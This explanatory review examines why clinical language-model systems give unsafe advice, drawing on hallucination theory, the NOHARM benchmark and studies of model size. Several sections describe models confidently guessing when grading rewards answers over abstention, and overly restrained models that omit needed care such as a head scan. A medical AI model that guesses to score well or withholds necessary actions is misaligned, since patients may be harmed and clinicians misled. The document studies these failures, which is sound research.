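# Why clinical AI systems are unreliable: the evidence on model size, training data, system design and oversight

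## How can a medical AI write fluently and still be clinically wrong?

Clinical AI systems help doctors and patients with diagnosis, treatment and medical paperwork. Many older systems do a single job, such as flagging a possible tumour on a scan. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program that produces text, and will answer almost any medical question typed in ordinary English. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians already use them. The models now score near the maximum on traditional tests of medical knowledge, yet some of their advice would injure a patient who followed it.

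Researchers have proposed four explanations for this gap. The models may be too small, the medical text they learn from may be too scarce or too poor, the system around the model may be badly designed, or the people and institutions that should catch its mistakes may be failing to do so. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, with a different cost. Before weighing them, it helps to understand how a model can write a sentence that is fluent but medically wrong.

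### Likely text comes before true text

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens, each given the text before it, gives the probability of the whole sentence. These probabilities depend on adjustable values called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models with between half a billion and 685 billion parameters on radiology questions.

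Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the model's parameters. The model predicts the next token in a very large collection of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. No step checks whether a sentence is true, so the model learns facts only indirectly, to the extent that the text is accurate and repeats them. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They often also collect human ratings of its answers and train it towards the ones people preferred. Further training on medical text is called medical adaptation.

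In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which a model learns things, using invented people so that they controlled every fact. They gave each person a name and six attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city), generated biographies from varied sentence templates, and trained a small model of 44 million parameters on them. Very early on, the model learned general patterns, such as that a university follows "studied at" and which universities are common. At that point it did as well as an ideal predictor with no information about any individual. Its score then stayed flat for a period whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to link particular people to particular facts only after this period.

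A medical model stuck in the early phase would write "start 500 mg twice daily for seven days" fluently, but it would base the dose on doses in general, not on the particular drug. Current models are presumably long past this phase for common drugs but may not be for rare ones. A less expected result was that as soon as the model had learned facts about individuals, it also made overconfident predictions about people absent from its training text. Repetition matters at larger scale too. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) followed OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and found that each encounter with a fact raised the probability the model gave it, followed by some forgetting.

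Language models also favor patterns that are common in their training data, and in medicine the rarer diagnosis is often the fatal one. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a junior doctor in an emergency department asks a model about a patient with atypical chest pain and slight changes on the heart tracing. The model lists muscle pain and anxiety first because those patterns are frequent in its training data. The doctor delays the blood test for heart damage, and the heart attack is diagnosed late. The reply was a reasonable continuation of the doctor's text, but doctors order that blood test to rule out the less likely diagnosis.

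### What a clinically sound answer has to do

A clinically sound answer is correct, complete, suitably uncertain, stable when irrelevant details change, and safe to act on. Earlier work supports looking beyond correctness. *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies from 2022 and 2023 and sorted the failings it found. Incorrect output and incomplete output each came up in 78 studies, unsafe output in 39 and irreproducible output in 38. These are counts of studies that mention a fault, not error rates. Most of the studies concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now dated, but the categories are still useful.

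In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman takes the blood thinner warfarin for an irregular heartbeat and has had burning on passing urine for two days. Near the end of the note, her family doctor adds that she slipped in the kitchen yesterday, hit her head, and now has a dull headache. The note has no recent kidney test result. The doctor pastes the whole note into an AI system and asks for a plan.

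A sound plan includes an urgent head scan, because a blood thinner can turn a small bleed inside the skull into a large one. It also includes a clotting test and, for the infection, an antibiotic that has little effect on warfarin. That means asking about her kidneys before choosing the antibiotic, since nitrofurantoin, the obvious choice, is suitable only if they work reasonably well.

Suppose the reply handles the infection perfectly but never mentions the scan. Every sentence in it is true. The mistake is an error of omission, which means the reply leaves out an action the patient needs. Such errors are hard to catch by reading because the text contains no false statement to notice. They made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues recorded.

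A model makes an error of commission when it recommends an action that is inappropriate for the patient. Here, it could recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole at the usual dose without mentioning the warfarin. Doctors often prescribe this antibiotic for urinary infections, so its name is very likely to follow "urinary infection" in text. But it also slows the body's clearance of warfarin, which could cause this woman to bleed.

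A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so a doctor should not be reassured if it names the same antibiotic in all twenty replies to a repeated question. Wind and colleagues call an answer dangerously overconfident when it is wrong, clinically risky and consistent. They define consistent as scoring at least 0.80 on a scale that reaches 1 when every repeated run selects the same option. They describe this score as a measure of stability, not a probability of being right. It is also separate from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and a perfectly consistent model can be badly calibrated. In their experiment, the models were nearly as consistent on high-risk wrong answers as on correct ones.

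A final check is to change a detail that should not affect the plan, such as making the retired teacher a retired cleaner or mentioning the fall before the urinary symptoms. If the plan no longer includes the head scan, the answer is unstable, and the patient's care depends on incidental choices by whoever wrote the note. Wu and colleagues built 1,000 variants of 100 real consultations by changing details that did not affect the right plan, and every model's performance declined.

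### Why facts seen only once lead to errors

Unlike omission and instability, confident falsehood has a tidy theory to explain it. Researchers call it hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, give the best-known account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining creates such errors even when the training text contains none, and that the errors persist because of the way developers grade models.

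The pretraining half of the argument starts with judging whether a statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. Suppose half the statements are true and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can classify them by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the cutoff, so it will also generate the error, at a rate at least twice the error's share of the mixture. If the classifier rejects true statements, the reasoning is longer. Pretraining makes the model's total probability below the cutoff roughly match the true total. But each true statement down there gets so little probability from the model that together they cannot account for it, and the remainder must sit on errors. Adding the two cases gives

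error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of possible errors, and δ a measure of miscalibration at the cutoff, which ordinary pretraining pushes towards zero.

The same inequality covers both fluent prose and the false dates in it. A person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is tiny. A name doesn't reveal a birthday, so a classifier that has not seen the date in training does badly, and the model must therefore do badly when it generates one. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so the lower bound on spelling errors is close to zero.

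Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts fall in the hopeless group. When someone draws samples from a large population, the fraction of draws that turned up exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, then about 20% of the birthdays the model will have to produce were never in the text. A pretrained model will fill those in with plausible dates, nearly all of them wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Facts that appear only once are more a sign of the problem than its cause, since a large number of them means that the text covers its subject thinly. By contrast, country capitals appear very often, and models rarely get them wrong.

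An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, already placed the cause outside both the network's architecture and the quality of the data. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records at a time, and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Transformer models (the design behind current chatbots) fine-tuned on biographies showed the same positive relationship. The exact coefficients varied with the model and the data, so Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide rather than a way to compute a hallucination rate. They also found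 that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately worsens calibration, cut hallucination by up to 40%.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", and to some extent they do, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

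In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

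Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the price in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 text prints 2 at this point, a slip; the 2026 version has 3.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. Raise t to 0.9 and the penalty becomes 9, at which point the 80% answer is no longer worth giving either.

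A three-point penalty for each wrong answer reverses the models' ranking on SimpleQA. o4-mini then averages about −2.1 points per question and GPT-5-mini about −0.5. This is a little unfair to both, since neither run's instructions mentioned a penalty. Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models with the scoring rule written into every question: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have newer successors. The four tested models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

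A crude safeguard shows how the incentive could affect developers. The model answers twice, and the system withholds the answer if the two disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

Grading is probably not the only pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that the same kind of training reduces some falsehoods, including common misconceptions. Both can be true if raters recognise familiar myths but miss unfamiliar fabrications.

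### Where the argument stops short of medicine

Much of this framework does not carry over from birthdays, film records and trivia to patients, and the largest gap is omission. The framework defines an error as a response that contains a falsehood, so a plan that omits the head scan counts as valid. It therefore explains little about omissions, which account for most of the severe harm measured by Wu and colleagues.

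The framework also ignores how serious an error is, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong approval date for a drug counts the same as a wrong dose. The scoring rule also gives abstaining zero points, which suits a quiz, but a patient with a bleed inside the skull gets worse while the adviser abstains. When Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. If abstaining instead loses 1 point, the answer that was 60% likely to be right, with an expected score of −0.6, becomes the better choice, and the break-even confidence falls from 75% to 50%. Referring the patient to a specialist is a third option, with its own drawbacks. "Abstain when unsure" is therefore sound advice for a medical system only if someone has specified what happens to the patient next.

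The interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is in every pharmacology textbook. When facts recur like that, the bound from once-seen facts is uninformative, and an error needs some other cause. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that, besides guessing at random, a model can reproduce a popular misconception or contradict the text it was given. Kalai and colleagues list falsehoods in the training text, models that represent a task poorly, and distribution shift, which in medicine means a difference between the patients or records a model learned from and those it is used on. They acknowledge that their theory would predict few false academic references, since references usually appear in many places, yet models are notorious for fabricating them. They suggest that poor representation could be to blame, which is plausible but outside the once-seen-facts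 theorem.

The framework does not cover missing information. The note omits the woman's kidney function, which a good doctor would ask about. Without it, nobody can judge the choice of nitrofurantoin from the question and answer alone, and the definition of an error excludes such cases.

The evidence that leaderboards affect model behaviour is weaker than the theorem about pretraining. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scoring would favour a model without the safeguard. It does not show that developers trained or selected their models using accuracy scores, and it did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different grading rules. The leaderboard explanation fits how companies advertise their models, but it remains an inference.

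Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable, whereas Moëll and Sand Aronsson write that research shows they "cannot be fixed". The bound that Kalai and colleagues derive applies to models fresh from pretraining. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers that otherwise prints "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless on a ward. No theorem can settle how much usefulness a hospital should give up for how much safety.

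### Four explanations and what would sink each

The industry acts most readily on the explanation based on model size. Moëll and Sand Aronsson repeat the common view that larger models generally perform better on medical tasks, and Wind and colleagues identify its underlying assumption, that higher accuracy implies safer behaviour. The testable claim is that, with everything else held fixed, models with more parameters make fewer dangerous errors, not just fewer errors overall. If accuracy rose with size across a series of models while dangerous errors stayed level, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A related claim concerns inference-time compute, the computation used while answering, such as longer reasoning or repeated sampling. Size also has a theoretical limit, because a larger model can store more information and represent it better, but cannot store a fact that its training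 text never contained.

In 46 of the 89 studies that Busch and colleagues reviewed, researchers criticised the models for not being optimised for medical use. If the data explanation behind this criticism is right, adapting a general model to medicine should make it clinically sounder. The fair test is to compare the adapted model with the general model it came from. If both make dangerous errors equally often, that is evidence against the explanation. External validation, meaning a test on patients from places or periods that supplied none of the training text, makes the comparison stricter. If a gain disappears at a new hospital, though, that counts against the particular training dataset but doesn't show whether broader data would have helped. Adaptation may also do harm. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on facts about new people, it quickly lost facts about the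 people in its earlier training data.

According to the design explanation, the model matters less than its deployment condition, the set-up in which someone uses it (for example, alone or with text that a clinician wrote). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a popular set-up, the system fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. In a multi-agent system, several model instances draft, review or combine answers. If the explanation is right, the same model should make markedly fewer dangerous errors on the same questions in a better set-up. It would be wrong if those errors barely changed between set-ups, even if accuracy did. Retrieval helps with facts the model never saw, but as Kalai and colleagues note, the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing.

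Weak oversight can explain why errors reach patients, but not why the AI's draft contains them. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. But high accuracy encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. If weak oversight is the problem, better-trained reviewers, more time, or stricter hospital and government rules should let fewer errors through, even with the same model. The explanation is wrong if competent reviewers with enough time miss as many errors as hurried ones, or if strictly governed hospitals see no less harm than lax ones.

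Model size, training data, system design and oversight can all contribute to a single accident. In another hypothetical case from Moëll and Sand Aronsson, a language model drafting a hospital discharge summary misreads a note about stopping a drug and lists the drug as continued. A rushed resident skims the draft and signs it. The patient's own doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient is readmitted. A larger model might have read the note correctly, and so might one trained on more discharge notes. A system that compared the draft with the pharmacy's list could have flagged the mismatch, and a resident with ten more minutes could have caught it. If any one of these changes would have prevented the harm, it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. An experiment that improves only the model, or only the checking, can show that the improvement helps, but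 not whether another change would have helped more.

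## How large is the gap between exam scores and safe clinical advice?

One of the most common tests of medical AI is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in a tidy paragraph and offers a few answers, one of which is always right. The best models now score so close to the maximum that their results barely differ. A doctor seeking advice about a patient has no list of answers to choose from, and the notes may lack the one fact needed to answer the question.

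Exam scores count right answers and safety tests count dangerous ones, so no single number measures the gap between them. Researchers can, however, measure how often a model's advice on a realistic case could severely harm the patient, then check whether the models with the best exam results are also the safest. Wu and colleagues built a detailed test of this kind, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine). They have revised their paper several times, most recently as version 4 in July 2026, and the models, the scoring and some headline figures differ between versions.

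### How a consultation becomes a test case

At Stanford Health Care, a primary care doctor can send a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the patient's records, without an appointment. Wu and colleagues started with 16,399 of these electronic consultations. They kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply, and three physicians picked out 149 with enough detail and clinical significance. Specialists then reviewed the 149, and one objection was enough to reject a case. The team made the 1,000 variants from the final 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, neurology and infectious diseases.

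To list everything a doctor might plausibly do for each patient, the team then used eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to generate 17,278 good and bad actions. Merging the duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. They used a nine-point scale that combines whether the action's benefits outweigh its harms with how badly the patient could suffer if a doctor took a wrong action or left out a right one. For 95.5% of the actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other.

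The system being tested reads a case and writes a management plan in its own words. Several language models then judge the plan against the specialists' list, according to the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the project page of ARISE, the Stanford–Harvard network that runs the benchmark.

### Why one missed scan outweighs several small mistakes

Wu and colleagues now rank systems by a severity-weighted F1 score, which combines two fractions. Recall is the share of the needed actions that the plan includes, so errors of omission lower it. Precision is the share of the recommended actions that are appropriate, so errors of commission lower it. The two combine as

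F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is low if either fraction is low. Severity weighting makes an action count for more when more harm is at stake. The early versions of NOHARM gave a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25, and these weights show how such a score behaves.

For the woman on warfarin who has a urinary infection and has hit her head, the specialists might list four things she needs, worth 36 points in total: an urgent head scan (25 points, because omitting it would be a severe error), a clotting test (5), an antibiotic that is safe with warfarin (5) and advice to drink plenty of water (1).

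Plan A includes everything except the head scan. It earns 11 of the 36 points, so its recall is 0.31. It includes nothing inappropriate, so its precision is 1 and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.31 / 1.31 = 0.47. Plan B includes the scan, the clotting test and the antibiotic, but omits the water and adds an abdominal scan she doesn't need, which is a mild error. Its recall and precision are both 35/36, so its F1 is 0.97. If every action counted equally, Plan A would score higher, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.75 for Plan B.

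The early versions used a blunter safety score. They added up the weights of all the errors in a case, capped the total at 25, divided by 25 and subtracted the result from 1. Plan A would score 0 and Plan B 0.92. Five moderate errors would reduce a case's score to 0, just as one severe error would. The F1 score can favor longer plans, because they have more chances to include the needed actions. Wu and colleagues found that recall rose with the length of the answer, so they added a penalty for long answers when they moved to the F1 score in version 3.

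### How often the advice could cause severe harm

Version 4 covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical references before answering. The worst system gave advice that could cause severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and the best in 2.9%. Both rates are below the 37% for the imaginary adviser who only reassures the patient. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), a company announcement, identifies the best system as the company's own product, LiSA, and gives its F1 score as 86.15%.

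Offering only reassurance would be severely harmful in about 37 of the 100 cases, so only those cases included an action the patient could not safely go without. In the other 63, a system could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. If about 80% of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, in line with the overall pattern, it left out a vital action in about 20 of those 37 cases, which is more than half.

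An early version of the paper allows a comparison of general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, all of which now have successors. The trade news site PPC Land lists the number of severe errors each system made per 100 cases:

| System | Severe errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| AMBOSS LiSA 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| o4 mini | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.1 |

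One case can contain several errors, so these numbers are higher than the share of cases with an error, which peaked at about 22% in that version. For the same reason, and because the product and the scoring had both changed by then, the difference between LiSA's 11.9 and its later 2.9% does not show a fourfold improvement.

The top ranking on NOHARM is in dispute. AMBOSS announced on July 28 that its product had come first, but a day later Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reported that Doximity Ask, a rival tool, had won. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, another competitor, told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests of systems with perfect memories, and that NOHARM had not been peer reviewed. Nadler has a commercial interest, but his point about re-tests is fair. The benchmark is public, and a company that learns its score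 and tries again could adjust its product to these 100 cases. Small differences between the leading products therefore deserve little trust. The finding that every system sometimes made severe errors doesn't depend on those differences, and re-tests would tend to make the errors look rarer than they are.

Lazarus also reports that 76.6% of harmful errors were omissions, a figure from version 2. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who co-chairs Doximity's physician review program, told Lazarus that developers need to bring such errors as close to zero as possible.

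### Do better exam results mean safer advice?

In version 2, the models' safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with their scores on general AI benchmarks and tests of medical knowledge. Either kind of score alone therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety scores (the square of the correlation). Exam results help predict how safe a model is, but they leave more than half of the variation between models unexplained.

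In Version 3, other benchmarks typically accounted for 62% of the variation in F1 and 53% of the variation in severe error rates across the full range of models, but only 20% and 9% among the top half. Exam scores can therefore distinguish weak models from strong ones, but they are almost no help in predicting which of two strong models is more likely to hurt someone.

Part of that fall is a statistical effect. Correlations weaken when researchers compare only models with similar scores, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. Exams with a low ceiling make this worse, because models that all score near the maximum have almost no differences in score to compare. Whatever the cause, exam scores are less useful to a hospital, because it will be choosing among the strong models.

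The best available models quickly approached the maximum score on MedQA and on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, but the best NOHARM scores rose only modestly. Developers who tracked only the exam results would have overestimated how much safer their models were becoming.

### What happens when the right answer is missing

Exam questions also always include the right answer among the options. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed that guarantee, using questions from MedQA, the broader biomedical set MedMCQA, and Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult real cases in the medical journal JAMA. The study tested 15 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the leading model at the time, but OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

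The first experiment kept the right answer and varied the number of wrong ones. With a single wrong option, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored above 90% on MedQA. Each further wrong option lowered accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy, but size helped less on real cases. In the Qwen 2.5 family, increasing the model size from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters reduced the drop in accuracy from adding a second wrong option from 14% to 7% on MedQA, but only from 14% to 10% on the JAMA cases.

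Guo and colleagues then replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and told the models to choose it once they had ruled out every other option. On the JAMA cases, which still had three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose it about half the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. The rest of the time, they picked a wrong answer. Random choice among the four options would give 25%, and all four of Google's Gemma 3 models did worse than that.

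The wording of the last option also affected how often GPT-5.2 chose it. When "None of the above" was replaced with "I don't know", the model chose that option only 25% of the time, and when it was replaced with "I need assistance", 20% of the time. All three options are equally safe for a patient, because none leads anyone to act on a wrong answer. The pattern fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess, although Guo and colleagues did not test how the models came to guess.

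Guo and colleagues call the difference between how often a model finds the right answer when it is present and how often it abstains when it is absent the "humility deficit". This deficit generally widened as models grew, so a rising exam score overstates the improvement in caution. Larger models don't necessarily guess more, since the deficit also widens if accuracy and abstention both improve but accuracy improves faster.

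Asking the models to write out their reasoning first helped only a little. On the JAMA cases, it raised the average abstention rate by 2.4 points but lowered average accuracy by 2 points. GPT-5.2 lost 13.2 points of accuracy on these cases.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing the correct MedQA answer with "None of the other answers" cut performance by up to 38%. They also cite a test of 34 models whose scores dropped significantly when researchers paraphrased the questions. Wu and colleagues tested models on variants of real consultations and found that weaker models lose proportionally more performance when details change.

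These experiments still use multiple-choice questions, and removing the best answer can be an unfair test in medicine. The second-best treatment is often acceptable, so choosing it when the best one is missing is not always reckless. A wrong diagnosis is harder to excuse. The results are evidence that exam scores depend on the exam's format, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a model would guess with real patients.

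### Does strict marking inflate the omissions?

A strict marking scheme produces errors of omission more easily than any other kind. If specialists have had time to reflect on a list of about 42 possible actions, the list is likely to contain more good ideas than a busy consultant would type in a reply. A short, competent plan loses marks for each good idea it leaves out.

The instructions in the early versions of NOHARM made this worse. Wu and colleagues ran each model with two prompts and averaged the results. The first told the model to maximise benefit and minimise harm. The second told it to avoid harm at all costs and to give no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary, so a model could omit useful actions because it followed the prompt rather than because it lacked medical knowledge.

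When prompts led the models to make more recommendations of uncertain value, GPT-5 became safer and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less safe. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern across their systems, with safety highest at a moderate level of restraint and lower on either side. Very selective models left out things that patients needed. This undermines the common assumption in AI safety testing that a system is safer when it gives less advice.

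The list may also bias the count, because the judges can score a recommendation only if it resembles an action that the specialists rated. If a system recommends something harmful that none of the eight models had suggested, no rating applies, and the error of commission may go uncounted. An unusual but sensible action would earn no credit for the same reason.

Two facts suggest that the omissions are not an artefact. First, the early versions counted an error as severe only if all three raters independently judged it severe, and otherwise downgraded it to moderate, so a failure to mention drinking water could not have counted as severe. Second, omissions remained the main problem after the team changed the scoring and replaced most of the models.

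In a separate test, at least one product also tended to do too little. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public, under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenEvidence leaned towards caution, as the paper's title indicates. The tendency to do too little therefore seems real, but it varies between products, and the exact share of omissions in NOHARM depends on its designers' choices.

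### Can a language model mark another model's advice?

Physicians rated the actions in NOHARM, but language models act as judges, identifying which of those actions a plan contains. A judge that failed to recognise "CT head now" as an urgent head scan would wrongly record an omission. A lenient judge could give full credit for a vague remark about "considering imaging". Using several judges reduces the effect of one judge's errors, but not of errors they all share. The team also reviews results by hand before publishing them on the leaderboard, which should catch gross errors. Measuring how many small errors remain would require comparing the judges' marks with physicians' marks on the same plans.

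Even a perfect judge will produce wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. For example, Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a company benchmark based on synthetic patients, originally required escalation to urgent care whenever any of the three most likely diagnoses had one of the top two severity ratings in the underlying dataset. Almost any chest pain could meet that condition. Clinicians who read the models' answers noticed that some marked wrong looked clinically right, so Cortico audited 150 cases and changed the rule. A warning now counts only if it names a dangerous condition, and a system that flags every patient with the same code scores zero.

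An answer key like the original would make sensible advice look negligent and reward a model that sent everyone to the emergency department. NOHARM is better protected against both problems because specialists rated each action for each patient and the F1 score penalises unnecessary recommendations. Its ratings still reflect practice at academic medical centres, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and a rural clinic might reasonably do less.

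### How physicians score on the same cases

An error rate of one case in four seems less disqualifying when compared with doctors' results on the same cases. For an early version of the paper, Wu and colleagues gave 30 of the cases to ten board-certified specialists in internal medicine. They chose three cases from each medical specialty: the ones with the best and worst average model performance, and one in the middle. The physicians could search the internet and use standard medical references, but not AI tools.

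The physicians scored lower than the best model on safety and lower than the average model on completeness, the share of cases in which a plan included every highly appropriate action. There was no difference in restraint. A later randomised study of 101 physicians also found that many AI systems outscored them.

All of these doctors had passed their exams and still left things out, so the gap between exam knowledge and a complete plan is not unique to language models. Some of the models' omissions may reflect how hard it is to think of everything.

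The comparison is less fair to the doctors than it looks, though. Generalists had found these questions hard enough to send to a specialist. Language models had also drafted the list of actions, so it probably contains the kinds of things they tend to suggest. Longer answers scored better on recall, and people write shorter plans than chatbots do. In a clinic, a doctor could also examine the patient, ask more questions or arrange a follow-up visit. The result is much stronger evidence about written plans for difficult outpatient questions than about who gives safer care.

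### Few of these tests involve real patients

NOHARM is unusual in starting from real consultations. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates recent comparisons between AI systems and physicians. It reports that leading models match or beat clinicians on selected diagnosis and treatment tasks, but that most studies rely on simulated patients and structured case descriptions. Such studies cannot establish that a system is safe or effective in real care, because whoever writes the case has already decided which facts matter.

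Even NOHARM's cases are tidier than the consultations they came from. Physicians altered details to protect patients' identities, and reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or filled in missing details in 61% of the cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the added information may have raised both model and human scores. The questions come from outpatients at one academic centre, and most are puzzling but not urgent, so the harm rates may not apply to hospital inpatients or to routine complaints such as a sore throat.

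Nobody acted on the advice, so the 2.9% and 24.6% measure how often a plan could have caused severe harm if a doctor had carried it out as written and added nothing. The actual rate of injury could be lower, because doctors might order a scan the plan left out. It could also be higher where records are messier than the test cases or where patients read the advice themselves.

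## Do larger models make fewer dangerous errors?

Developers usually release a model in several sizes. The largest need a data centre, while the smallest run on a computer that a hospital already owns. Many hospitals are not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, so they need a model that runs on site. If the safety of the advice depends largely on model size, hospitals that use small models for this reason are accepting extra risk, and one remedy is to wait until large models are cheap enough to run on site.

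Few experiments count dangerous errors at different model sizes. Most measure something related, such as exam accuracy, the overall quality of health advice, or refusal of unethical requests. Larger models usually do better on all of these.

### The evidence in favour of size

One of the most consistent results comes from *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which larger models had higher average safety scores in all five model series compared by size. The test used 2,345 generated three-turn conversations in which a user works towards a request that breaks one of 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, such as how to deny treatment to uninsured foreign patients until they pay. Two language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and their scores tracked those of human annotators fairly well (rank correlation 0.80). Qwen3, for instance, averaged 5.60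 with 8 billion parameters and 6.40 with 32 billion.

This result bears only indirectly on clinical errors, because a model could refuse every one of these requests and still omit a necessary head scan. The result is also weaker in English. Liu and colleagues tested three pairs of medical models in Japanese and English, and counted a conversation as passed if every reply scored above 2. The larger model of each pair passed more often in Japanese. In English, only HuatuoGPT-o1 improved with size, from 9.5% to 15.4%. II-Medical passed 8.0% of the time at both 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and MedGemma did no better with 27 billion than with 4 billion. Training could also outweigh size, since the medically tuned II-Medical model with 32 billion parameters scored 4.85, below the untuned Qwen3 with 8 billion.

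Larger models have a clearer advantage on exam questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions and compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. The larger model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 13.4 points on MedBullets, a set of hard patient cases for exam preparation, but only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, where the model judges whether a research abstract supports a conclusion. This is plausibly because PubMedQA supplies the relevant text, so a model with less stored knowledge is at little disadvantage.

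Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer choices from the three exam-style sets. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the larger models' lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, with an increase in all six pairs. Multiple-choice exams therefore make the gap between small and large models look smaller than it is when the models have to produce their own answers, as they would for a doctor.

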